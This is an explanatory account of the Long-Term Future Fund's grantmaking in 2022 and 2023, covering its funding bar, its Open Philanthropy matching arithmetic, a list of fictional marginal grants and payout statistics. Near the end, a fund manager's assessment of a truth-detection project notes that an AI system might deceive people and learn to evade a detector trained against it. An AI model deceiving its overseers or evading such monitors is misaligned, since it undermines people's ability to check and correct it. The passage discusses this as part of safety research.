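The fund received about 360 applications in the first four months of 2023, all after the bar had gone up. Most of those applicants should probably have applied even if they had known about the higher bar, since an application takes a few hours and nobody knows their score in advance. That knowledge would have been more useful to somebody deciding whether to leave a job or turn down a PhD place on the assumption that a grant would follow. A commenter on the August post made this point, giving relocation as an example of a decision that depends on knowing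 one's chances.

Lack of time only partly excuses the managers for not telling applicants that the bar had gone up. They generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund, and one was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath of FTX's collapse. But a warning would have taken only a sentence on the application form, which the managers did find time to revise. Bergal wrote that the fund had been significantly less reliable over the previous year, especially since the collapse, and apologised to the applicants affected. Another person wrote under EA Funds' announcement that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to close AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. Parikh apologised and asked for details.

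### Separation from Open Philanthropy

The LTFF was also losing the guaranteed part of its income, which came from Open Philanthropy. Over the previous year, the foundation had also paid all of EA Funds' running costs, and the two organisations shared people. Bergal had worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021 while she chaired the LTFF, and Max Daniel had a similar double role at the EA Infrastructure Fund. Claire Zabel, who supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly met Parikh to advise him.

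After the FTX Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both became keener to have a second grantmaker that outsiders could recognise as independent. Open Philanthropy staff approached Parikh with proposals in early 2023. That summer, EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down, and explained that Parikh would stop reporting to Zabel and that matching would replace the fixed grant. Parikh hoped that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy if it provided less of the money. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk that one organisation's mistakes would damage the other's reputation.

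Applicants had little reason to expect different decisions as a result. Zhang and Parikh did not expect the fund's worldview to change substantively, though they thought the fund would be slightly less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes. The change in income mattered more, because the number of grants would now depend directly on how much the public gave.

The six-month match provided $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. It excluded gifts from very large funders because Zabel thought matching them would make the funds dependent on existing major donors.

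Did the match make a donation three times as valuable? That depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money, and Zabel said that it would probably have gone to other grantmaking for long-term causes. Zhang worked through the consequences in a comment. Suppose that a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does v times as much good as a dollar spent by the LTFF. Each donated dollar then moves two dollars from the less valuable use to the more valuable one, so the donation is worth

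1 + 2 × (1 − v)

If each dollar Open Philanthropy put into the match would otherwise have done as much good as 0.9 LTFF dollars, a donor's dollar added only 1.2 LTFF dollars of value. If it would have done as much good as 0.1 LTFF dollars, the donor's dollar added 2.8. The fund's applicants would get three dollars in grants either way, but a donor who trusted Open Philanthropy to spend its money well had much less reason to be impressed by the match.

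Michael St. Jules, a forum commenter, suspected that the match was partly a farewell gift. He noted that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar so far that about half of its earlier long-term grants no longer met it, and he thought the LTFF might not meet it either. Parikh had cited the match and the foundation's past grants as some evidence that it thought well of the funds. Zabel's explanation at least partly supports St. Jules on this point. She wrote that people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement, although the foundation had often thought that the funds supported valuable projects it hadn't come across itself.

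### The sum in the August appeal

Zhang and Parikh published their appeal on 29 August 2023. They wanted the LTFF to have $6.2 million for the next six months: $6 million for grants, at $1 million a month, and $200,000 as the fund's share of EA Funds' running costs. Parikh extrapolated from past donations and expected individuals to give about $700,000 without any further prompting. Open Philanthropy would add twice as much, which left a gap of $4.1 million:

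0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1

6.2 − 2.1 = 4.1.

If the match had been unlimited, a third of the gap, or about $1.37 million, would have been enough to close it. But the expected donations would already use $1.4 million of the $3.5 million match, leaving $2.1 million. The next $1.05 million from donors would use that up and bring in $3.15 million altogether. The remaining $0.95 million had to come from donors with no match at all:

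1.05 + 0.95 = 2.0.

Zhang and Parikh asked for $2.7 million, which was $2 million more than they expected. Adding Open Philanthropy's full $3.5 million brings the total to $6.2 million.

EA Funds had asked for less at the start of the month. It estimated that the LTFF would fall short by $3.84 million and that an extra $1.27 million from the public would be enough. The second figure was too low, because matching all those donations would have taken about $4 million, more than the cap allowed. With the cap, the same plan needed about $1.78 million in extra donations. The August appeal corrected the error and added the running costs.

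On 11 August, the managers gave their six-month target as $5 million, but on 29 August they wanted $6 million for grants. They linked both figures to the bar of 2.5 and did not explain the increase. They also left existing money out of the later calculation, although on 11 August they had counted roughly $1 million in reserves and firm promises. They may have regarded that money as already committed.

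The managers were appealing for enough money to return to the bar of early 2023. Even if donors had given all of it, an application scoring 2.2 would still have fallen below that bar.

### MATS participants and the cost of waiting

Some of the applications could not easily wait for donors. In June 2022, the LTFF gave $316,000 to MATS (then called SERI MATS), a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. A year later, many participants were applying to the fund to continue the research they had started there, and Habryka described their applications as highly time-sensitive and of higher quality than usual.

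Habryka had reservations about the fund and had avoided raising money for it publicly, but he supported the appeal partly because of these applications. He thought the next $1.3 million, for which donors would need to give only $430,000 before matching, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support a much smaller proportion.

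So the fund had helped pay to train people and, a year later, was short of money to employ them. Bergal thought that Open Philanthropy might fund some of the MATS participants. But a researcher whose programme has ended needs an income fairly soon, and may take a job elsewhere while a funder waits for Christmas donations.

When a donor asked how much a delay would matter, Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the funds as $140 three months later, or about $350 six months later, when the match would have expired. He called these mostly gut impressions, and they aren't very consistent. The match alone turns $100 into $300, so the last figure implies a penalty of only about 17% for a six-month delay, compared with 40% for three months.

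Tyler Maule, another commenter, found the 40% hard to believe. He argued that if money was really so much scarcer in August, the fund should give people half of what they asked for and pay the rest after the large donors arrived. He would rather support 14 researchers under an awkward arrangement than 10 similar ones with all their money up front.

Zhang thought living on a 12-month grant was already quite rough. He expected that many grantees with three months of money would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies. He also thought it was hard to hire someone for so short a period, and perhaps impossible to support a graduate student for part of a term. He was not sure Parikh's 40% was right. He saw the choice as one between money the fund already had and money a donor might be thinking of giving later but had told no one about, which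 the managers could not plan around.

Maule had a point about the arithmetic, but Zhang's reply explains why the fund did not give smaller grants to more applicants when it ran short of money. Parikh had answered a similar proposal under the earlier announcement, from a volunteer organiser who would have preferred 30% of a budget to a rejection. He was comfortable with adjusting budgets, and some applicants already offered several versions, but he worried that people would feel unable to turn down a bad offer from a funder. When money was short, an independent researcher was therefore more likely to be refused than to be offered a much smaller stipend.

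### The September and December updates

On 13 September, two weeks after the appeal came out, Linch Zhang (2023) reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money in the bank and extremely credible promises. With the match, this came to $3.3 million. He thought the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more.

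That description was optimistic. The fund could now spend about $550,000 a month, just over half of its $1 million target. Zhang estimated that this would pay for every project the managers would have funded with $1 million over six months, and about half of the additional ones they would have funded with $5 million. Lowering the bar to 2.5 required the full $5 million, so an applicant who read the update should not have concluded that the standard of early 2023 was back.

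Donors needed to give about $650,000 more to use up the match. They had done so by 21 December, when Zhang announced that Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million for the LTFF had run out. The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its match, and Zhang did not expect it to use the rest before the deadline at the end of January.

To claim the whole match, the LTFF must have raised at least $1.75 million from other donors, for a total of at least $5.25 million. That is about 85% of the sum in the August appeal, and slightly more than the $5 million the managers had associated with a bar of 2.5. But Zhang did not give a new figure for the bar in his December announcement about donations.

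## The August 2023 list of fictional grants

By 11 August 2023, when the bar was 2.9, the Long-Term Future Fund had published a list of 20 fictional grants, sorted by how much money it would have to raise before making each one. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh wrote the post, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, with help from Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager. They thought people often expect a donation to pay for a charity's average work, or even its best, when it pays for work the charity would otherwise have dropped.

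The managers published similar lists in November 2023 and in 2024, the second titled *The grant decision boundary*, but those included only applications close to the funding bar. The August list covers a much wider range, from grants the fund would make even if it had almost no money to grants it would have refused in any year.

### How Zhang and Parikh made the list

Parikh ranked applications from the previous six months by score, added up their costs from the top, and grouped them by the budget the fund would need to get that far down the list.

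For example, five invented applications might score 4.1, 3.3, 2.8, 2.4 and 1.9, and cost $40,000, $60,000, $30,000, $70,000 and $50,000. The running totals are $40,000, $100,000, $130,000, $200,000 and $250,000. With $100,000 the fund can pay for the first two, and with $200,000 for the first four. If Parikh had used those two budgets as his levels, the $200,000 group would contain only the third and fourth applications, since $100,000 would already pay for the first two.

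Zhang and Parikh picked some applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones. The random selection makes the list more useful than the long write-ups in the payout reports, where managers discussed the grants they found interesting. But no manager ever scored the fictional grants. If Zhang combined one applicant's project with another's background, the managers might have scored the result quite differently from either original.

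Managers scored applications carefully only when they were near the funding bar, which was 2.5 for most of the six months. The list is therefore more reliable about which applications fell just above or below 2.5 than about the order of the best and worst ones.

Zhang and Parikh warned that the ranking probably did not match any single manager's views closely. One of their three top examples was $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity research organisation. Some managers and advisers would not have funded any biosecurity work on so small a budget.

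### The five budgets

Each budget in the list covers six months. The third column below gives the difference between each budget and the one before it, and the last gives the total price of the examples.

| Budget | Matching bar | Extra money | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Higher than the fund had ever used | $100,000 | 3, costing $99,000 |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $900,000 | 4, costing $209,500 |
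| $5 million | 2.5, the bar from November 2022 to July 2023 | $4 million | 5, costing $107,500 plus one hourly wage |
| $7.5 million | 2.0, the bar before November 2022 | $2.5 million | 4, costing $164,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0, lower than the fund had ever used | $2.5 million | 4, costing $129,000 |

The first and last budgets were mostly thought experiments. Zhang and Parikh expected that with $100,000, many of the managers would quit and the rest would spend their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the managers might have looked for better projects themselves, or reconsidered their policy against saving money, before funding everything at that level.

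The $5 million budget was the fund's target, close to the $4.55 million it spent on average every six months in the year to March 2023. The $1 million budget was roughly what the fund already had.

The current bar of 2.9 fell between these two levels, so $1 million would not have paid for everything that scored above 2.9. Zhang and Parikh wrote that they would have to raise the bar again unless more donations arrived.

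Because the budgets are running totals, a donor has to subtract to see what a gift would add. In Zhang and Parikh's own example, the fund raises $1.2 million. It can then pay for nearly everything at the first two levels, which leaves

$1.2 million − $1 million = $200,000

for the $5 million level. That level contains $4 million worth of projects, so the fund can afford only 5% of them. At its average grant of $34,600, this is about 6 grants out of 116. It can afford nothing at the $7.5 million or $10 million levels.

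The same subtraction explains Zhang's September estimate that $3.3 million would pay for about half of the $5 million level, since (3.3 − 1) / 4 is 58%.

Some of the applicants behind the $5 million examples were probably still waiting for an answer. In his September question session, Zhang wrote that the fund was holding applications that scored above the old bar but below the new one until it had more money, while also trying to refer them to other funders. The grants on hold that summer therefore included those that scored between 2.5 and 2.9.

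The list also gave applicants the least information at the $5 million level. The three examples at the $100,000 level would use up nearly the whole budget, so they show about as many grants as the fund could make. The five at the $5 million level represent more than a hundred grants. Applicants whose chances depended on the fund reaching its target had to judge those chances from a few short descriptions.

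### Research and learning at each level

Eleven of the 20 examples are about a person doing research on a grant or learning new skills.

| Budget | Applicant | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science | A year of independent research on new ways that advanced AI models fail | $55,000 |
| $1 million | Former research manager at an effective altruism organisation | Four months to deal with a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research, possibly on digital sentience | $32,000 |
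| $1 million | Physics PhD student | Four months to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $1 million | Researcher with a machine learning PhD | A year on a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
| $5 million | Gifted recent master's graduate in machine learning | Nine months of work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations | $75,000 |
| $5 million | AI governance researcher with legal expertise | Two weeks on a paper about antitrust law and cooperation on AI safety | $2,500 |
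| $5 million | Cybersecurity PhD graduate | Learning about AI safety and doing original research | $50 an hour |
| $7.5 million | Computer science PhD graduate with an earlier upskilling grant and no substantial results | A year to move into agent foundations | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Junior software engineer | Six more months of alignment research at a notable institution, with a budget for upskilling | $40,000 |
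| $10 million | Student with a bachelor's thesis on existential risk | Extra money for a philosophy master's at a renowned university | $12,000 |
| $10 million | Master's student in conflict and security | A degree with a focus on AI and geopolitics | $75,000 |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Agent foundations is a more mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them.

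The cost of a grant doesn't explain its position on the list. The fund would pay the machine learning researcher $10,000 a month if it had a budget of $1 million, but it would need $10 million to give the philosophy student $12,000 in total. A $2,000 grant to send a PhD student to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference fell below every funding bar the fund had used, because the managers did not think the research was particularly impactful. The low cost probably did help the physics student, who wants less than $1,900 a month. The fund could pay for 16 people like him to change fields with the money for the interpretability grant.

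Qualifications explain more, but not everything. Three of the four people in the top two levels have a PhD or are studying for one. The computer science graduate at the $7.5 million level has a PhD too, but she achieved little with an earlier grant to learn about machine learning safety and now wants $85,000 to start on a different field. Adam Gleave told applicants in 2020 that the fund set a higher standard for a second grant than for a first, and this example is consistent with that policy. With a score between 2.0 and 2.5, her application would have been approved before November 2022 but not afterwards.

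The former research manager is perhaps the most informative case. He ranks above the master's graduate, who has a clear plan and a senior collaborator, even though he has no definite project and part of his grant would pay for physical therapy. This is probably because he has already held a responsible job in the field and the managers have some idea of what he can do. Oliver Habryka reasoned similarly about Tegan McCaslin in 2019. A newcomer with equally vague plans should not have expected the same treatment.

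Working at a good institution was not enough to get funded. The junior engineer already does alignment research at a notable institution and asks for less than the average research stipend in the table, but his request would have been below the bar at every point in the fund's history. Zhang and Parikh did not explain why. His work may have been weak, or the managers may have thought that the institution should pay him.

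Learners appear at four of the five levels, so the fund was not opposed to upskilling in general. The physics student and the cybersecurity graduate already had advanced technical training they could apply to a new subject. Both requests for help with a master's degree are at the bottom of the list. Jonas Vollmer had included student scholarships in his invitations of 2020 and 2021, and students who read those posts could not have known that the managers might score such requests below 2.0. But two examples don't establish a policy against degrees, and a stronger student might have scored higher.

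### Zhang's typical early-career applicant

In an aside in this post, Zhang described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate. He wrote that in these cases the managers did not find the specific proposal very compelling.

He described several versions of this applicant. One has a fairly prominent AI safety or biosecurity researcher as a mentor and wants 6 to 12 months of living costs for a project. The project excites the mentor but not the fund's managers or advisers. Another applicant wants to take AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. A third wants time to read and think about which global catastrophic risks matter most before choosing a career.

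These applicants might have shown their interest by joining a local effective altruism group or a reading group on existential risk. Zhang rated the median application of this kind a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so the fund would have approved it until November 2022 and refused it after that.

Zhang would have been more favourable if he saw further signs of dedication, a more substantial track record, exceptional talent, or another reason to expect an early investment in this person to turn out notably well. He would have been less favourable if he saw signs of deceit or a tendency to take risky action without consulting others. Rumours of bad conduct could also count against an applicant, even if the Community Health team, which handles such concerns in effective altruism, would find them too minor to investigate.

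Nearly all of these are facts about the person, and most take months or years to change, so an applicant could not do much about them by rewriting the proposal. Zhang's example shows that the managers could refuse a grant despite a mentor's support if they disagreed with the mentor about the project. This is the most surprising part of the account, because many newcomers would assume that a well-known researcher's enthusiasm was enough.

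In the Zhang question session, Eth explained why the fund would consider paying for a project that did not impress it. For many grants of this sort, he wrote, the main expected benefit was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, and the first project mattered much less.

Eth was answering a question about how much money an additional AI safety researcher is worth, and his rough numbers help to explain the managers' choices. He assumed that a researcher who is only just worth funding costs about $100,000 a year. With a discount rate of 10%, paying that salary indefinitely is equivalent to a single donation of

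$100,000 / 0.10 = $1 million.

He guessed that a decent number of people would be worth ten times as much as this barely fundable researcher. Suppose that a $40,000 stipend gives the field a 1 in 100 chance of gaining somebody of that quality, who would be worth $10 million and cost $1 million to employ. The expected gain is

0.01 × ($10 million − $1 million) = $90,000,

which is more than twice the price of the stipend. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected gain is $18,000 and the grant is a bad use of money. The chances here are invented, and it is doubtful that anybody could tell a 1 in 100 applicant from a 1 in 500 one by reading a form. But the sum does show why a sign of exceptional talent could outweigh an uninspiring proposal, and why reasonable managers might score the same graduate very differently.

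Eth thought Zhang's typical grant was well below the bar in September 2023 because money was so short. Over longer periods, he expected the marginal grant in the wider field to be only a bit better than Zhang's, so on his view these applicants had applied at a bad time.

### What the account predicts

Asya Bergal had estimated that raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.5 would have excluded 28% of all the grants the fund made earlier in 2022. Zhang's applicants had a median score between the two bars, so if Zhang was right, the increase should have excluded a larger share of them.

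To see how much more, assume that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The shares above each bar would be:

| Bar | Share of these applicants who get a grant |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 64% |
| 2.5 | 36% |
| 2.9 | 18% |

In this example, the November increase removes 44% of the successful applicants, and the July increase then halves the number remaining. The standard deviation is a guess, and a larger one would make the fall smaller.

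After November 2022, stipends for students and recent graduates with little track record should therefore make up a smaller share of the published grants, and the people who still got them should look stronger than earlier recipients. The number of these stipends might not fall, because applications were increasing. The payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 includes grants from before and after the change, so it allows a partial test.

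An applicant could not apply these percentages to herself, however, because Zhang was describing only people whom the managers already considered borderline. He left out everyone they rejected easily, and a recent graduate who recognised herself in his account might have been in that group.

### How far applicants could rely on it

Zhang and Parikh wrote for donors, and other people used the list for the same purpose. When Zhang and Parikh appealed for money later that August, they sent donors to the $5 million level to see what an extra dollar would buy. They also suggested that donors choose between the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund partly by whether that level excited them more than the other fund's marginal grants. Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, a 2023 fundraising page for the LTFF, mentions the list too. (Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their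 income to effective charities.)

Donors seem to have found the post useful. One commenter had previously read through the fund's grants database by hand to learn what it supported. Another had considered giving elsewhere because they knew so little about the fund's methods, but now expected to keep donating. The person who selected the post for the forum's front page had been sad to hear that EA Funds would stop sharing all of its grants publicly, but became much more likely to recommend the LTFF after reading the post.

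Applicants had a harder time using the list, because its descriptions contain so little about the people. Two physics students could request the same $7,500 to spend four months changing fields and receive scores of 3.5 and 1.5. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that an applicant's quality and fit with the project significantly affected the managers' assessments, and that their list gave only limited information about either. That information comes mostly from single words such as "gifted" or "junior", and few applicants know which of these a fund manager would use to describe them.

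This is a good reason to take seriously their advice not to tailor applications to the higher levels. They argued that a person's own interest and enthusiasm are crucial to a project's success. A philosophy student who rewrote her plans as interpretability research would still have had a philosopher's background, and perhaps less interest in the work. She could still reasonably conclude from the list that she should look for a university scholarship first and treat the fund as a long shot.

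The software commenter went further and took the post as a reason not to seek funding. They called their thoughts "ramblings", so they shouldn't be read as a firm decision. But the list was weak evidence for that conclusion, because none of its 20 examples was a software project that the commenter could use for comparison. The $5 million level also included some fairly modest work, such as $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish.

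Another reader asked what fraction of applications succeeded in each area, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. They pointed out that a small random draw would include few applications from a less common area, even if those applications succeeded as often as the ones in AI. Similarly, an unusual kind of project may be missing from the list only because few people applied to do it.

In reply to a reader's question, one fund manager explained that a score of zero was in principle as good as burning the money, while a negative score meant that the project would do harm on balance, ignoring its cost. An application that scored 1.8 could therefore be well below the bar even though the managers thought it would do some good. Rejecting the junior engineer would not have meant that they thought his research was worthless.

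Managers also used the scale differently. The one who explained the zero point usually gave a low positive score to a grant that seemed slightly harmful but not very worrying, so that more confident colleagues could outvote that manager. Another gave such grants a negative score, but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly. This difference can decide a close case. If two managers give 3.5, a +1 from the third brings the average to 2.67, which passes a bar of 2.5. A −1 for the same mild doubts, if nobody asks for a change, brings it to 2.0, which fails.

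Someone else asked whether three people too weak to get individual grants might do better if they applied as a research group. A fund manager, speaking only for themselves, thought this was unlikely unless the group offered something extra, such as better mentors or evidence that its members kept each other on track. The manager agreed that being an independent researcher "kinda sucks in a variety of ways", but guessed that the fund slightly favoured individuals in practice, if it favoured either.

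One reader asked other questions that a list of examples could not answer, such as how the managers judged the results of independent research, how they decided whether an upskilling grant had succeeded, and which applications they regretted refusing. The reader also asked whether applicants requested enough money and how they could avoid gaps between grants. Someone about to live on a stipend for a year would probably have learned more from answers to these questions than from another 20 examples.

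The main criticism of the method came from a reader who suggested that Zhang and Parikh should have made each application's chance of selection in the random draw proportional to its cost, since donors care about what they get per dollar. The fund's grants ranged from $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, so an unweighted draw of a few grants might produce only small ones. One of the people answering for the fund agreed that the suggestion made sense.

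If a level had ten grants of $10,000 and one of $100,000, half the money would go to the large grant, but a single random draw would pick it only 1 time in 11. The reader's method would pick it half the time, which would give donors a better picture of where their money goes. The 19 examples with a fixed price cost an average of about $37,300, close to the fund's real average of $34,600, so the simple draw did not produce an unusually cheap list overall. It did produce a rather cheap set at the $5 million level, where three of the four fixed prices were $15,000 or less.

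The simple draw was better for applicants, who wanted to know what happened to people like themselves. It counted each applicant equally, whether they asked for $7,500 or $120,000. A draw weighted by cost would have left out most of the small requests, including many from people trying to enter the field.

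## Grants made from January 2022 to April 2023

The LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 gives the month the managers decided each grant. They raised the funding bar in November 2022, so the list covers ten months under the old bar and five under the new one. Readers can therefore check whether grants to people learning the field became rare, as Zhang's account of the typical early-career applicant suggests they should have.

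Bergal and colleagues put the total paid out for the 327 grants at $12.16 million. The August 2023 post by the Long-Term Future Fund has lower totals, with 263 grants from 878 applications, worth about $9.1 million. Those figures run from March 2022 to March 2023, and the pace is nearly identical:

327 / 16 = 20.4 grants a month

263 / 13 = 20.2 grants a month.

The acceptance rates are further apart, at 30.0% (263 of 878) in the August figures and 37.4% in the payout report. The August rate is based on every application the fund received, probably including some that applicants withdrew and some that the managers had not yet decided on. The safer estimate for someone about to apply was 30%.

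### How to sort the grants

The payout report has long write-ups of some grants, followed by a table of 261 grants totalling $10.03 million. The figures below use only the table, because most of the grants with write-ups are also in it and would otherwise be counted twice. This leaves out at least one grant that has a write-up but isn't in the table, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start an organisation that assesses AI risks.

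Adding the 52 private grants brings the total to 313, 14 short of 327, and the report does not explain the difference. In the table, 69 rows describe a grant without naming the recipient. The table is still close to the August post's count. It lists 224 grants from March 2022 to March 2023, and adding a proportional share of the private grants, about 42, gives 266, compared with the published 263.

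A grant counts here as AI safety if its one-line summary mentions AI or machine learning, or names a recognisable AI safety topic or programme. Each of these grants then goes into one of five groups:

- **Learning or career change:** the summary mentions study, a course, new skills, or a move into the field.
- **Independent research:** the money pays a person or small team for a research or technical project, and the summary does not mention learning.
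- **Both:** the summary mentions research and learning.
- **Degree support:** the money helps with a PhD, a master's degree or a thesis.
- **Organisations and programmes:** everything else, including training programmes, events, outreach, assistants and equipment.

The sorting and totals are this reference's own, not the fund's. The research group includes some people who worked in an academic lab or with a senior researcher, so it is slightly broader than independent research in the strict sense. Some rows are hard to place, and another reader would probably move several. Jay Bailey's $79,120 for "work in ML for AI Safety" counts as research because the summary does not mention learning, though he may well have spent much of the time studying. Daniel O'Connell's $54,250 to "investigate AI alignment options" counts as a career change.

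### Before and after the higher bar

November 2022, when the fund decided 19 of the listed grants, is left out below because the bar changed during that month and the table gives only the month of each decision.

| Kind of grant | Jan–Oct 2022: grants | Median | Share of money | Dec 2022–Apr 2023: grants | Median | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or career change | 21 | $8,333 | 5% | 9 | $14,136 | 7% |
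| Both | 5 | $43,600 | 3% | 9 | $26,150 | 8% |
| Independent research | 50 | $31,552 | 33% | 28 | $25,000 | 46% |
| Degree support | 10 | $11,190 | 5% | 2 | $5,153 | 0.4% |
| Organisations and programmes | 30 | $29,784 | 29% | 14 | $24,172 | 23% |
| Not AI safety | 48 | $15,000 | 25% | 16 | $9,900 | 17% |
| All | 164 | $20,000 | 100% | 78 | $15,650 | 100% |

The fund made 15.6 grants a month after the change, compared with 16.4 before it. The grants were smaller on average, so monthly spending on them fell from about $682,000 to $544,000. The number varied widely from month to month. The managers decided on only three of the listed grants in December, just after FTX collapsed, and 29 in March.

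Monthly applications had gone up. At the monthly averages already given, the fund received roughly 690 applications in the first ten months and 429 in the last five, so it made about 24 listed grants per 100 applications under the old bar and 18 under the new one. The drop is about a quarter, close to Bergal's estimate that the new bar would have excluded 28% of earlier grants. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two sets of applications were different and some people waited months for an answer.

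That drop did not affect independent researchers much. The fund made 5.0 research grants a month before November and 5.6 afterwards. The decline was mostly in work outside AI safety, such as biosecurity and forecasting, which fell from 4.8 grants a month to 3.2. Support for degrees fell more steeply, from one grant a month to two in five months. This is consistent with the fictional list of August 2023, where both requests for help with a master's degree were at the bottom. But two grants are too few to prove much, and students may apply more often at other times of year.

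Research's share of the money rose from 33% to 46%, partly because of two grants. Alexander Turner received $220,000, and a team he led received $115,411. Without these grants, the share would have been 38%.

The fund made five grants of more than $200,000 before November 2022, including $401,537 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and $316,000 for MATS. Turner's was the only one after that. Some of the earlier spending reflected plentiful funding as well as the lower bar. In July 2022, the fund gave Conor Sullivan $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. The manager who assessed the game later said he probably would not make the grant again, because it had produced no high-quality work and because money had become scarcer.

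### Did learning grants become rare?

The fund made 26 grants that were at least partly for learning from January to October 2022, and 18 from December 2022 to April 2023. Their share of all listed grants rose from 16% to 23%, and their share of the money rose from 8% to 14%. A simpler count of grants whose summaries mention upskilling or skills, regardless of how they were sorted, gives a similar result, with 12 from January to October 2022 and 13 from January to April 2023. The later 13 range from $5,000 to $50,000.

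With numbers this small, a rise from 16% to 23% could easily be chance. But the expected change was a fall, possibly a steep one. Take the invented bell curve from the discussion of the August list, on which the success rate of borderline early-career applicants dropped from 64% to 36%. If the learners in the table were all people of that kind, and applied in proportion to everyone else, the number of grants from December to April should have been about

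26 × (429 / 690) × (36 / 64) = 9.

The fund made 18, which would seem to refute the prediction. The trouble is that learning grants were unusual in early 2022 and common by the summer. Only two of the 26 date from January to April, and 22 date from June to October. If one takes just those five summer and autumn months as the starting point, with about 345 applications, the sum becomes

22 × (429 / 345) × (36 / 64) = 15,

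and 18 is not far off. On this second comparison, the share of learning grants barely moved, from 24% to 23%. So the answer depends heavily on which part of 2022 one compares with, and nothing in the record clearly favours one choice. Summaries from early 2022 are often as vague as "support to work on technical AI alignment research", which could conceal some learning. On the other hand, when a reader asked about the long-term results of upskilling grants, the fund replied that it had been making them in large numbers for only a few years, so part of the growth was probably real.

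The share of grants going to learners could also have stayed steady while the fund's standard became much harder to meet. If 40 learners applied in one period and 80 in the next, and the fund accepted 20 each time, the table would look the same for both periods even though the acceptance rate had halved. The fund did not publish its rejections, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

The applicants may also have been stronger in 2023. The managers thought that applications were improving, and a few features of the table point that way. Before November, five of the 26 learning grants also mention research. After it, nine of the 18 do, so a person who wanted money to study was more often proposing to produce something too. Very cheap requests vanished as well. Eleven of the earlier 26 were for less than $5,000, such as $745 for Ardysatrio Haroen to take part in the ML Safety Scholars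 programme and $1,400 for somebody to continue an online course in reinforcement learning. The smallest of the later 18 was $5,000. (Some of the small grants in 2022 went to people on that one programme, so its timetable may explain part of the change.)

A few people received more than one grant, and the summaries of their grants became more specific over time. Amrita Nair received $1,000 in July 2022 for three months of upskilling to find out whether technical AI safety suited her. In February 2023 she received $5,000 for another three months to work on an experiment proposed by Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher and former manager of the fund. Max Kaufmann received $7,000 in April 2022, then $20,000 in November to pursue research and test his fit for it, then $45,000 in March 2023 to work for nine months with Owain Evans and others. When they applied under the higher bar,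 both could point to work done under earlier grants, which first-time applicants in 2023 could not.

A reader asked what fraction of people who received learning grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public figures. It said that some light internal checks suggested the grants were often useful for getting people into such work, and that it was trying to arrange outside evaluations because it might be biased about its own grants. Someone else replied that the success rate would affect how readily they recommended this path to others. That seems right, and the rate would have mattered even more to a person deciding whether to leave a job for six months of study.

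### Funding people more than projects

The write-ups give managers' reasons for some of the research grants, and several managers were unenthusiastic about the research itself.

The fund granted Alexander Turner $220,000 for a year of work on shard theory, which tries to explain how systems trained by reward develop their own values, and on the internal workings of such systems. Oliver Habryka said he strongly disagreed with most of the research directions Turner had chosen over his career. Turner's earlier attempts to formalise when AI systems would seek power had not excited him, and he was not very excited by shard theory either. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years.

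Habryka argued that he kept underestimating how much insight Turner would get out of these directions. He thought it was more important to encourage work that shows a funder to be partly wrong about a line of research than work whose effects the funder could already predict. He also liked one recent project on its own merits. Turner's team had found that they could change a language model's behaviour by adding a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity as it ran. Habryka saw this as an obvious thing to try that might help. But he regretted the academic presentation of the power-seeking work, which had led people to read too much into the results.

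This is a sensible way to fund research when nobody knows which approach will succeed, but it doesn't help beginners. Habryka could judge the quality of Turner's work separately from its direction because he had years of it to read, and the fund had already supported Turner several times. A manager who dislikes a first-time applicant's direction has little else to judge the applicant by.

Thomas Larsen had less to read when he considered $167,480 for Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos to continue a project they had begun at MATS. The four wanted to extend a method for detecting when an AI system represents a statement as true, whatever it says aloud. The method looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that behaves like a probability of truth. If the model gives statement q a probability P(q), then its probability for the opposite statement should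 satisfy

P(q) + P(not q) = 1.

The original researchers trained their detector to satisfy this rule without using labels for which statements were true. The team proposed to consider two statements, p and q, together, which adds more rules, such as that the probability that both are true cannot be higher than the probability that p is true.

Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He expected the method to improve the monitoring of AI systems a little, but not to fix the underlying problem. A laboratory that caught its system deceiving people would have to either carry on anyway or train the system against the detector, and the system could then learn to evade it. On the team's chances, he noted that the proposal was not very specific, that its two best ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and that none of the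 four team members had an established research record.

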